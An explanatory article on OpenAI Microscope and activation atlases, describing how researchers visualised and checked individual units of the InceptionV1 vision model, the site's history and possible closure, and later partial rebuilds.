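# OpenAI Microscope and Activation Atlases: Catalogues of the Units Inside Vision Models

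## Vision models, their units and what it means to picture one

OpenAI Microscope was a website with pictures showing what each part of several image-recognition networks responds to, with one page per part. An activation atlas is a map made of similar pictures that shows which combinations of parts tend to become active together. Researchers at Google and OpenAI made both, along with some related interfaces, between 2018 and 2021. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

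Nobody programs the detectors in a vision model by hand, so researchers have to study them to find out what they do. Engineers choose how many layers the network has and how many detectors are in each. Training then sets millions of numbers, called weights, by running labelled photographs through the network and adjusting each weight in the direction that improves the answers. The trained network works, but its makers have no record of what each weight is for.

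### The running case: InceptionV1

Most of the research uses one network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues named GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and later authors mostly call InceptionV1. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the correct label was not among the five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images. That result combined seven networks, each run on 144 crops of every image. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%, which is the fairer figure here because the catalogues picture a single network.

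InceptionV1 is a classifier that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. Both the classes and the training photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The organizers collected the images from the web and paid online workers to check them. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. Very few of the classes are kinds of people, although people appear in a great many of the photographs. Breeds of dog make up 120 of the classes, because the organizers wanted to test fine distinctions, and as a result the catalogues contain a large number of detectors for fur, snouts and floppy ears.

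The network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a few hundred detectors, and the network applies every detector at every position of a grid laid over the image. At a given position, a detector takes the numbers that the previous layer produced in a small window around that spot, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, the output of detector *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

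a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k,j(dx, dy) · a′_j(x + dx, y + dy))

where a′_j is the output of detector *j* in the previous layer, the sum runs over all those detectors and over the offsets (dx, dy) inside the window, and b_k is a constant. The weights w do not depend on *x* or *y*. That is what makes the network "convolutional": the same wheel detector, with the same weights, runs in the bottom left corner and in the top right.

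The network begins with a few ordinary layers of this kind, followed by nine larger blocks, which Szegedy and colleagues label 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Each block runs detectors with several window sizes side by side and joins their outputs. Block 4c, for example, has 512 detectors: 128 with a 1×1 window, 256 with 3×3, 64 with 5×5, and 64 on a path that first takes local maxima. The network has 22 layers with weights, but interpretability researchers usually treat each block as one layer and write "mixed4c", or just "4c". "4c:447" means detector number 447 of that layer.

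Three of these layers come up often. The sizes below are from Szegedy and colleagues, and the descriptions are from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the article by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues that introduced the atlas.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Detectors | Numbers per image | What the layer seems to represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 | textures and simple patterns |
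| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | eyes, leaves, water and other things that many classes share |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 | things close to the classes themselves |

Towards the end of the network, the grid gets coarser and the number of detectors grows. Neighbouring positions in mixed4c are 16 pixels apart in the image, but the patch that affects each position is much wider, so the patches overlap. Patches are wider still in later layers, which is partly why a late detector can respond to most of an object and an early one only to a bit of its edge.

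### A layer's output as a cube

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, treats a layer's output for one image as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the detector. In a toy version, the image is a car parked on grass, and the layer has a 2 × 2 grid of positions and three detectors.

| Position | Wheel detector | Window detector | Grass detector |
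|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each column holds the values of one *unit*. The wheel column has four values because the network ran the wheel detector in four places, and together they form a crude map of where the wheels are. Each row is the *activation vector* at one position. At the bottom left it is (5, 0, 1), meaning a lot of wheel, no window and a little grass. Each entry, such as the 5, is one *activation*. In the real mixed4c, a column has 196 entries and an activation vector has 512.

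Suppose the next layer has a unit that adds window activations in the top half and wheel activations in the bottom half, and subtracts window activations in the bottom half and wheel activations in the top half. For this image its total is 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 − 1 = 15. If the car is upside down, the rows swap and the total is −15, which the network replaces with zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar unit in the real network, a car detector in mixed4c that draws on window detectors in the upper part of its field and wheel detectors in the lower part.

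After mixed5b, the network averages each unit over all positions, then computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages for each class, called the class's *logit*. If the toy cube were the last block, the averages would be 2.25 for wheels, 2 for windows and 0.75 for grass. A car class with weights 2, 1 and −1 would then have a logit of 4.5 + 2 − 0.75 = 5.75. Because this step only adds and multiplies by constants, researchers can split the logit exactly by position, and the bottom left corner contributes 2.25 of the 5.75. For earlier layers they can only approximate the split, because the layers between those and the logit are not linear.

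The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. The probability of class *c* is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, where z is the logit. If three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 84%. If the second logit drops from 2 to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 94%, although its own logit hasn't changed. Because a class's probability can change solely through other classes' logits, much of the work described below measures effects on logits.

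### The trouble with the word "neuron"

Most of the literature uses the word "neuron", which has two meanings. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a neuron is a single cell of the cube, one detector at one position. In the atlas article, the network runs the same neuron on every patch of the image, so a neuron is a whole column of the toy table. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, uses both meanings. Its list of definitions gives a neuron a position and calls the column a "channel", but one of its captions identifies a neuron as unit 11 of mixed4a, with no position.

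Mixed4c has 512 neurons if each channel counts as one, and 100,352 if every position in a channel counts separately. OpenAI meant whole channels when it announced that Microscope would show "every neuron" of its models. InfoQ (2020), in its report on the launch, refers to "units, which are analogous to neurons". Below, "unit" always means the whole channel, which is one detector with one set of weights, applied at every position.

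### Two ways to picture a unit

Unlike the toy table, a real layer has no headings. OpenAI's announcement gives an example of a claim a researcher might want to make: unit 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. The weights don't label 4b:373 "wheel", so someone has to work that out, usually by starting with pictures.

One kind of picture is synthetic. In a technique called *feature visualization*, a computer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. With some precautions against meaningless high-frequency patterns, this produces an image full of what activates the unit, such as curves for a curve detector or a dog that couldn't exist for a dog-head detector. The other kind is a *dataset example*. The computer runs a large collection of real photographs through the network and keeps those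 that activate the unit most.

Everything in a synthetic picture is there because it raised the unit's activation, so, as Olah and colleagues argue, the picture establishes a causal link between what it shows and the activation. A photograph also contains plenty that has nothing to do with the unit. A detector for snorkels and a detector for clear blue water could share most of their top photographs, and those photographs alone would not be enough to tell the detectors apart. However, a synthetic picture is an extreme stimulus that the network would never meet in practice, and it may show only one of several things that excite the unit. Photographs are better at showing this variety, and they can also show what excites the unit moderately, but only within what the collection contains.

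An example from *Feature Visualization* shows how synthetic images and photographs work together. The first synthetic image for unit 143 of mixed4a had a pair of eyes and curves that bent downward, so one could reasonably have concluded that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once and pushed them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had curves bending upward, which suggested that the unit detected fur in general. The photographs were broadly consistent with this. They included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, which would have been hard to predict from the synthetic images.

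*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that replacing a unit's picture with a word such as "fur" loses information. InceptionV1 has several units for floppy ears, which appear to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" fits all of these units, so it can't distinguish between them. No short phrase adequately describes some other units, such as 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

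The legibility of single units also varies by layer. According to the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, the synthetic pictures for units in mixed5b, the last block, are mostly nonsensical collages. Yet the atlas article finds that mixed5b is the layer closest to the output classes. The two findings are compatible because the appendix pictures one unit at a time, while an atlas pictures averages of whole activation vectors. The late layers may be orderly in a way that single units don't show, and this possibility is a large part of the case for having atlases as well as catalogues.

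InceptionV1 is also a favourable case. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons the paper says were unknown. Success in naming this network's units is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

### From 2017 to 2021

The main publications came out within three and a half years, nearly all of them in Distill, an online journal that specialized in interactive articles. *Feature Visualization* appeared in November 2017. Its appendix had synthetic pictures of every channel in InceptionV1, so a catalogue of a sort existed well before Microscope. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in March 2018 and combined such pictures with attribution for one image at a time. Attribution estimates how much each part of a layer raised or lowered a class's score. The atlas article, published in March 2019,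 covered a million images.

*Zoom In*, written at OpenAI, opened the Circuits project in March 2020. It proposed to go through InceptionV1 unit by unit and read from the weights how each one is built out of earlier ones. Readers of that work needed a shared reference where they could look up a unit such as "4c:447", and OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020 partly to provide one. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) applied the same methods to CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's units respond to written words as well as to pictures of things.

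## How Microscope pictured every unit, and what remains of it

OpenAI generated Microscope's synthetic pictures with Lucid, an open-source library that implements the methods of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. That article is therefore the best guide to how the pictures were made, although OpenAI may have changed some settings to handle so many units.

### From random noise to a picture of one unit

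The first thing to settle is the objective, meaning the quantity that the computer will try to raise. *Feature Visualization* lists five.

| Objective | Quantity to raise | Subject of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one unit's activation at one position | one detector in one place |
| Channel | one unit's activations at all positions | one unit |
| Layer (DeepDream) | the squares of all activations in a layer | whatever the layer responds to strongly |
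| Class logit | a class's score before the softmax | one class |
| Class probability | the same class's probability | one class |

Most images in the article use the channel objective, which suits a catalogue of units. This objective rewards activation at every position, so the picture tends to fill with copies of whatever the unit detects. The neuron objective gives a single copy. The appendix of *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at the neuron objective's images for layer mixed4c, where units respond to things as complicated as houses and dogs on leashes.

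For pictures of classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred to maximize the class's logit rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' logits. The resulting image needn't look much like the class. They also considered that the softmax formula might simply be hard to optimize through, but an alternative formula meant to avoid that difficulty seemed no better to them than the raw probabilities.

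Once it has an objective, the computer fills an image with random noise and calculates how the objective would respond to a small change in each pixel. The list of those responses is the gradient. A very simple unit might have an activation equal to the brightness of one pixel minus that of the pixel to its left. Its gradient would be +1 for the right pixel and −1 for the left. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image brightens the right pixel and darkens the left, and enough of these steps produce a sharp edge between them. For a unit in mixed4c, the computer has to calculate the gradient back through every layer between the unit and the pixels, and repeat the calculation at each step because the gradient changes as the image does.

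A short tutorial, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, has the whole step in a few lines. It averages the unit's activation over all positions, takes the gradient *g* of that average, and divides *g* by its own standard deviation so that steps have a similar size throughout. The update is

image ← image + s · g / σ(g)

where *s* is the step size and σ(g) the standard deviation. The code then clips every pixel to the permitted range and starts again. In training, the same kind of calculation adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

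### Why the plain method fails

On its own, this procedure fills the image with fine, high-contrast patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* likens them to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network makes a mistake. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects usually appears too, but the patterns still dominate the image.

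Nobody fully understood these patterns in 2017, though the article identifies one likely contributor. Some layers move their window two pixels at a time instead of one. With a window three pixels wide, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the pixels between them fall inside only one. The gradient is larger at the pixels covered twice, so it contains a checkerboard whatever the unit responds to. Pooling layers, which summarize small neighbourhoods by a single number, have a similar effect.

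Researchers had tried many remedies, and *Feature Visualization* arranges them by how strongly they constrain the image. One family penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step. This removes noise, but it also weakens genuine edges, which are differences between neighbouring pixels too. The strongest methods allow only images that a second network, trained on photographs, could have generated. These images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second network, which is a serious drawback in a catalogue meant to document units.

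The article's own pictures rely on a milder constraint. Before each step the computer moves, resizes and turns the image slightly at random, so that only patterns that still work after such changes keep growing. A checkerboard one pixel wide depends on lining up exactly with the windows, and a wheel doesn't. The sequence at each step was:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
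2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how the image was represented during optimization. They used a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine (a Fourier representation), instead of a grid of separate pixels, and scaled it so that all frequencies had equal energy. In photographs the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so they measured those correlations in the training images and optimized in colour coordinates with the correlations removed. The same images were still possible, but each step now leaned towards broad shapes instead of fine speckle. The pictures were better and developed faster.

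It isn't clear why this works so well. If the new description only sped up the optimization, the plain method would eventually reach the same pictures, and it does keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. But the new description also seemed to reduce the fine patterns when every other precaution was switched off, which suggests that it changes where the optimization ends up. A unit's picture therefore depends partly on the method used to make it, so two catalogues of the same network can have different-looking images for the same unit without either being wrong.

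With these settings, each image took 2,560 steps of Adam, a common optimization method, at a learning rate of 0.05. A catalogue of InceptionV1 with one picture for each of 5,804 units needs almost 15 million steps, and each step runs at least part of the network forwards and then backwards.

### Asking for several different pictures

The computer produces a set of varied pictures by optimizing several images together and adding a penalty for similarity. One such set corrected the first guess about 4a:143, the fur detector.

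The penalty needs a measure of likeness. *Feature Visualization* builds one from a table G for each image, in which

G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

with the sum running over all positions. The entry is large if units *i* and *j* tend to be active in the same places. The computer then compares the tables of every pair of images by cosine similarity, a number that is 1 if two tables have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common, and subtracts the similarities from the objective. Because the sum runs over positions, the table barely changes if an object moves from one corner to another. Moving the same dog around would therefore not count as variety.

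For unit 5a:9 this produced several kinds of ball. But pushing the pictures to differ can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, an example the article gives. It can also split the range of things a unit responds to in unnatural ways. Nothing in the optimization favors putting soccer balls in one picture, golf balls in another and tennis balls in a third.

### Photographs and drawn test patterns

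The dataset examples on Microscope were the patches of training images that produced each unit's highest activations, according to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020). A patch is more useful than the whole photograph because a unit in a middle layer responds to only part of the scene.

These photographs are a check on the optimizer, since nobody altered them to activate the unit. But the photographs that activate a unit most strongly can be unrepresentative. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) therefore divides the range between zero and a unit's highest recorded activation into ten equal intervals and picks photographs at random from each, to show weak and moderate responses too.

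Even a careful sample can mislead, because different things occur together in photographs. Many of the images that most excite 3b:379, a unit in mixed3b, contain clocks. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argue that the unit detects curves, and that clocks are just a common place to find them. But a person browsing its dataset examples could reasonably label it a "clock detector".

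A synthetic tuning curve can separate the two ideas. The technique comes from neuroscience, where researchers show an animal a series of artificial images that differ in one respect and record how a cell's response changes. For 3b:379, Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves, varying their orientation and how tightly they bent. They ran every drawing through the network and plotted the activations as a heat map with one property on each axis. The best drawings had no dial, hands or numerals, but they raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on real photographs.

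The heat map also shows that the active region is roughly a triangle, which a set of photographs could not have shown. The region has this shape because the unit responds to a narrow range of orientations when the curve is nearly straight and a wider range when it is tight. A detector of oriented curves ought to behave this way, because a nearly straight line points in one direction along its whole length, while a tight curve turns through many directions and is likely to include the one the unit responds to.

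Drawn patterns can also test rival descriptions, such as the idea that 3b:379 responds to any shape with the right orientation, curved or not. Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, found weaker responses, and then gradually rounded the corners. The strongest response rose at each stage. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. However, the heat map has wispy streaks where a barely visible change in orientation or bend moved the activation by several standard deviations. The unit does detect curves, but it is brittle, and neither an optimized picture nor a row of top photographs would have shown that brittleness.

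*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits series, does the same for units that respond where fine texture meets coarse. Its test images have a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. The method depends on being able to draw a feature and vary it smoothly, which is easy for curves and textures. This is much harder for the later layers, because there is no obvious way to change one dog's head gradually into another. A tuning curve also shows a unit's response only to the shapes someone thought to draw.

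### How the site was organized

Microscope had two main concepts, a location and a technique. OpenAI compared the location to where a person points a microscope and the technique to the lens (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks*).

Microscope organized units by model and layer. It drew each model as a graph, with layers as nodes and edges showing which layer fed which. Each node contained that layer's units, usually hundreds of them. To find the car detector 4c:447, a visitor would open InceptionV1, choose the node for mixed4c and then select unit 447.

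Synced lists four techniques available at launch: feature visualization, DeepDream, dataset examples and synthetic tuning curves. Most worked at only one level. Feature visualization needs a single unit, so it could not be applied to a whole node. DeepDream maximizes the activity of a whole layer, which gives a rough idea of what the layer responds to but doesn't distinguish between its units.

Each unit had its own link, and much of the site's usefulness to researchers depended on this. Someone who wrote that 4c:447 combines a wheel detector with a window detector could link to all three units, and a sceptical reader could open them and look. Before Microscope, the reader would have had to install the software, try to load the same network and generate the pictures again.

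### The models

Sources disagree on how many models the site had when it opened. OpenAI's announcement gives eight in its first sentence but later says that the initial release "includes nine frequently studied vision models". InfoQ and Synced reported eight, while Analytics India Magazine and VentureBeat reported nine. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) gives both, eight in its own text and nine in a passage it quotes from OpenAI.

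Nine is the better-supported figure, because it comes from the sentence that describes what the release contained. A complete list of names would settle the matter, but none of these reports printed one. Between them they identify four models:

- AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012
- a version of AlexNet labelled "Places", after a collection of photographs of scenes
- InceptionV1
- ResNet v2

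Counting the two AlexNets as one model would turn nine into eight, though that is only a guess at how the discrepancy arose.

OpenAI planned to add models and techniques in the following months. CLIP is the best-documented addition. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that researchers used Microscope to study CLIP's units. An undated web article about the Microscope interface lists "CLIP Resnet 50 4x" among the networks visitors could open. The article also mentions the number 13, but it is unclear whether this refers to models or techniques, so it doesn't establish a final count of either.

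OpenAI wrote on the Microscope site, as quoted by The Next Web, that the collection covered hundreds of thousands of neurons and that the peculiarities of each model had made it harder than expected to get everything working smoothly. VentureBeat put the number of images in the millions.

### Why OpenAI built it

Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter were the main contributors. Schubert had worked on the 2017 article and Carter on the atlas, so both knew how tedious it was to make such pictures one at a time. The models and the software were already public, but OpenAI wanted to cut the time it took to look at a unit from minutes to seconds. The team credited this speed with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had been looking for. This is plausible, because a researcher who can see each unit in a second can scroll through a whole layer and notice something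 odd, rather than looking only at units she already has a question about.

Another reason was confusion over names. OpenAI's announcement jokes about five versions of InceptionV1, but the confusion is a real problem because a unit's number identifies it only within one particular set of trained weights. Training starts from random values and treats all positions in a group alike, so the wheel detector at position 373 could as easily have ended up at any other. If someone trains the same design again, unit 373 will be something else. A link to a Microscope page identifies the model, the layer and the unit.

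A systematic set of visualizations can also take hundreds of GPU hours, by OpenAI's estimate, which is a small expense for a large laboratory but may be too much for a student. Interpretability was otherwise a cheap field to enter, and the team wanted to keep it that way.

OpenAI thought the site's main value would be as a set of "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over many years, and hoped that neuroscientists would use it too. Biologists know a great deal about the fruit fly because thousands of them have studied the same animal. Similarly, several groups could describe the same few networks and build on each other's descriptions, as long as the reference stayed available.

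### What is known about the closure

There seems to be no public notice of Microscope's closure, and no public date or reason for it. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI's announcement page still introduced the site as a new release, linked to its pages and encouraged people to reuse its images, with no mention of a closure.

It is almost as unclear when Microscope closed, if it did. The undated article about the interface describes a working site and mentions ChatGPT, so its author presumably wrote it after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and any closure would have come later still. However, the article is a repost of unknown origin, and its description could have been out of date when it appeared. Rebuilds don't prove much either, since people also copy things that still work. Without better records, it is safest not to rely on being able to open Microscope, and to leave the date and cause of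 any closure blank.

All the unit links led to the same site, so they all fail when it is unavailable. OpenAI's announcement links to each of the three units in its car detector example, and without those pages the example is only a claim with three numbers in it. Readers lose less when an article printed its own pictures of a unit than when it relied on the link for evidence, because then they also lose the photographs and test plots they could have used to dispute its claims.

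The numbers still identify the units, because the trained network exists independently of the website, as does the code. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also released the images under a Creative Commons licence, so people who saved copies can share them. For InceptionV1, the 2017 appendix is an older substitute that has pictures of every channel and doesn't depend on Microscope. Its notes are still a good introduction to the network. According to them, mixed4c is probably the most rewarding layer to start with, and units in mixed4d begin to react to several unrelated things.

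### Two partial rebuilds

In the summer of 2026 Akanksha Devkar published a new browser for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. For each of 5,804 units, it shows one optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most, in order of activation. Each photograph appears next to a crop of the region that contributed most to the activation. The site describes the optimized image as a hypothesis about what the unit responds to and warns against treating any of the pictures as a definitive label.

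The underlying dataset has about 63,800 rows. One synthetic image and ten photographs for each of the 5,804 units would make 63,844, so the set looks complete.

Ernesto Bocini's *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* covers CLIP RN50x4, which the undated article calls "CLIP Resnet 50 4x". For each of 2,560 units, the dataset has up to 100 photographs from ImageNet and an image made with Lucid. A hundred photographs show much more of a unit's range than ten do, though all of them still come from the top of the ranking. CLIP also didn't learn from ImageNet, and if a unit responds to something that rarely appears in ImageNet, even its top hundred photographs may be poor matches.

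Bocini's description of the dataset gives the layer only as "Image encoder blocks". A number such as 123 therefore doesn't identify a single unit, because many layers in the encoder have a unit 123. The last group of layers in RN50x4 has 2,560 channels, so the units probably come from there, but this is worth checking before citing one.

Neither rebuild has synthetic tuning curves, and neither covers AlexNet or ResNet. For most of Microscope's models there is nothing comparable to either.

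### Checking that the numbers still match

Unit 447 of mixed4c in a rebuild is the same unit that a 2020 article calls 4c:447 only if the rebuild uses the same trained weights and numbers the channels in the same order. This is easy to get wrong. The 50-line tutorial, for instance, uses InceptionV3, a later network whose unit numbers don't correspond to those of InceptionV1. Even serious work often uses converted copies. *The Missing Curve Detectors* used a version of InceptionV1 from Lucent, a port of Lucid to another programming framework, and made small changes to it.

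Counting the units is a quick first check. The sizes Szegedy and colleagues published for the nine blocks and the three ordinary layers before them add up to 5,808, while Devkar's total is 5,804. The difference is reassuring, because Lucid's copy of the network has 508 units in mixed4a where the published design has 512. A network built exactly to the published design would have four units too many, and would certainly have different weights.

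The count wouldn't reveal a change of order, though. The best test for that is to look up units that surviving articles identify by number. The last column below shows which part of the block each unit belongs to, assuming the block joins its outputs in the usual order (1×1 windows, then 3×3, then 5×5, then the path with local maxima) and numbering starts at zero.

| Unit | What the rebuild should show | Where the description comes from | Window |
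|---|---|---|---|
| 3b:379 | a curve in one orientation | *Curve Detectors* | 5×5 |
| 4a:97 | several kinds of curved shape | *Feature Visualization* | 1×1 |
| 4a:143 | fur | *Feature Visualization* | 1×1 |
| 4b:237 | car windows | OpenAI | 3×3 |
| 4b:373 | wheels | OpenAI | 3×3 |
| 4c:447 | cars | OpenAI | 5×5 |
| 4e:55 | cats, foxes and cars | *Feature Visualization* | 1×1 |
| 5a:9 | balls of several kinds | *Feature Visualization* | 1×1 |

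Units in the 1×1 group come first, so they keep their numbers even if a conversion has swapped the later groups. A rebuild could therefore pass the tests on 4a:143, 4e:55 and 5a:9 and still misnumber most of its units. 3b:379 and 4c:447 are better tests for this error. In mixed4c, the first two groups take up numbers 0 to 383 and the 5×5 group takes up 384 to 447, so the car detector, 4c:447, is the last unit in its group. It would move to 191 if a copy put the 5×5 group before the 3×3 group, and to 448 if a copy started counting at one.

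How distinctive the unit is also matters. The 2017 appendix mentions many wheel detectors in mixed4c alone, so finding a wheel at roughly the right place is weak evidence of a match. A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars is much harder to match by accident. For 3b:379, the orientation is the feature to compare, because mixed3b has ten curve detectors that differ mainly in which way the curve faces.

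Pictures can differ between recipes, so comparing activations is a more decisive way to check whether the channel numbering matches. A researcher can run one photograph through Lucid's copy of InceptionV1 and the rebuild's copy, with the same cropping and scaling of pixel values, and compare a layer's outputs channel by channel. If the numbering matches, the two lists of values agree apart from rounding. If someone has reordered the channels, the same values appear in different positions, which show the new order.

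Bocini's dataset makes a similar check possible for CLIP. Its description doesn't say which layer the units belong to, but each photograph's file name includes its rank, the activation it produced and its index in ImageNet. One can fetch the photograph, run it through OpenAI's published weights and look for the layer in which the unit's activation matches the recorded value. A few photographs for a few units should be enough to identify the layer.

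## Reading a unit's page and checking what it is said to detect

A unit's page consists of pictures, and whoever looks at them supplies the description of what the unit detects. OpenAI's researchers treated these descriptions as hypotheses. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that certain units of InceptionV1 detect curves, and they recommend the same seven for other units. Four involve showing the network optimized images, dataset examples, drawn curves, and photographs rotated step by step. The other three involve the weights. A catalogue provides the optimized images and dataset examples, and readers mostly have to collect the rest of the evidence themselves.

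### From the pictures to a claim that could fail

A reader can start with the unit's synthetic image and list every description that fits it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) uses unit 4b:409 as an example. Its top photographs suggest a dog-head detector, but the unit could also be a snout detector with a wide field of view, or it could respond to a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthetic image has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a real dog, which favours "dog head". Listing the possible descriptions helps when choosing a later test, because the test is only useful if they predict different results.

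The next step is to compare the image with the dataset examples. The description should cover all of them, and any exception is worth following up because it may be the only sign that something else also excites the unit. Sometimes the photographs change the description altogether. Unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Its photographs show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle" fits better. Whether to name a unit in that layer after an abstract shape or a familiar object is partly a matter of taste.

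The photographs on a page are extreme cases. In Devkar's rebuild of the InceptionV1 catalogue, a page such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0* shows only the ten photographs that activate the channel most strongly. To see weaker responses, a reader has to run the network and sample photographs from every band of activation. If the description is right, the strongest band should contain clear instances of the described subject, the middle bands flawed or partial ones, and the lowest band very few. If an unrelated subject turns up in the middle bands, the unit probably has a second role.

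The fourth step is to inspect the weights from the layer before. Most InceptionV1 units with a 3×3 or 5×5 window don't read the previous block directly. The network first mixes that block's units into a smaller set of intermediate units, so a researcher has to multiply two sets of weights together:

W_k,j(dx, dy) = Σ w_k,m(dx, dy) · v_m,j

Here v_m,j is the weight from earlier unit *j* to intermediate unit *m*, w_k,m is the weight from *m* to the unit of interest *k* at one offset in the window, and the sum runs over all *m*. The result is approximate because the formula ignores that the network replaces negative totals at the intermediate units with zero. For a 5×5 window, each earlier unit gets a 5×5 grid of numbers. *Visualizing Weights*, another article in the Circuits series, recommends drawing these grids side by side as small pictures so that readers can see where each earlier unit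 excites or inhibits the later one.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the earlier unit may be barely active. A weight of 2 on an activation of 1 adds 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an activation of 20 adds 10, so the weights need to be checked against activations on real photographs. Microscope didn't show weights when the first curve article came out in 2020, although OpenAI's team expected to add them soon. Checking them therefore required either the model itself or the separate weight pages that the team linked to.

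The fifth step is to see which units in the next layer take strong input from this one. A curve detector should feed detectors of circles and spirals. If its strongest connections all went to fur detectors, the description would need rechecking.

The last check uses artificial stimuli, like the curves drawn to test 3b:379. For a dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a head from different angles. This is more work, and they say that arguments from weights usually take less effort in late layers.

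### The car detector, part by part

In its announcement, OpenAI gave the example of 4c:447, which it described as a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. This description contains four claims, and each could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 4b:373 detects wheels | Plates, clock faces and plain drawn rings excite it as much as wheels do. It would then be a detector of round things. |
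| 4b:237 detects windows | Any dark, shiny panel excites it as much as a window does. If only the windows of buildings fail, "car window" survives. |
| 4c:447 detects cars | Empty roads excite it, or cars cut out and placed on a plain background don't. |
| 4c:447 is built from the other two | The weights from 4b:373 and 4b:237 are near zero or negative where a car would have its wheels and windows, or removing them barely changes the response to cars. |

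The published evidence is strongest for the last claim, because Olah and colleagues found windows above wheels in the weights they examined. The claim is also easy to test, since an upside-down photograph of a car should excite the unit much less than the same photograph the right way up. If the response stayed the same, the unit would have to rely on something other than this arrangement, such as paintwork.

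OpenAI describes 4c:447 as "built from" two units, but the diagram of this circuit in *Zoom In* includes a third unit from the same layer, 4b:491. To test how much the two named units matter, one could set their weights to zero, run a few hundred photographs of cars through the model, and measure how far the activation of 4c:447 falls.

In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car signal from 4c:447 over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than feeding it into a better car detector as one would expect. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves units, because later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present as long as the two rarely appear together. This doesn't refute the claim that 4c:447 detects cars, but it makes the fifth step much less useful from this layer on. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with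 five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Families of units in the first five layers

Most units in the early layers are simpler than this. Olah and his OpenAI collaborators sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, which are groups of units that detect variations of one thing, such as the same shape at different angles. According to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the work, 85% of units in the first layer belong to two families, while mixed3b has more than a dozen families.

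| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | edges at various angles (Gabor filters); contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | edges again, now regardless of exact position or which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer); tiny curves; corners; textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves; high-low frequency detectors; small circles; triangles; absence of colour |
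| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries of objects; larger curves; spirals; partings in fur; small heads |

Some of these families have a simple explanation in their weights. The mixed3a detector for black-and-white images has almost only negative weights, which come from colour detectors, so it is active when no colour detector feeding into it is.

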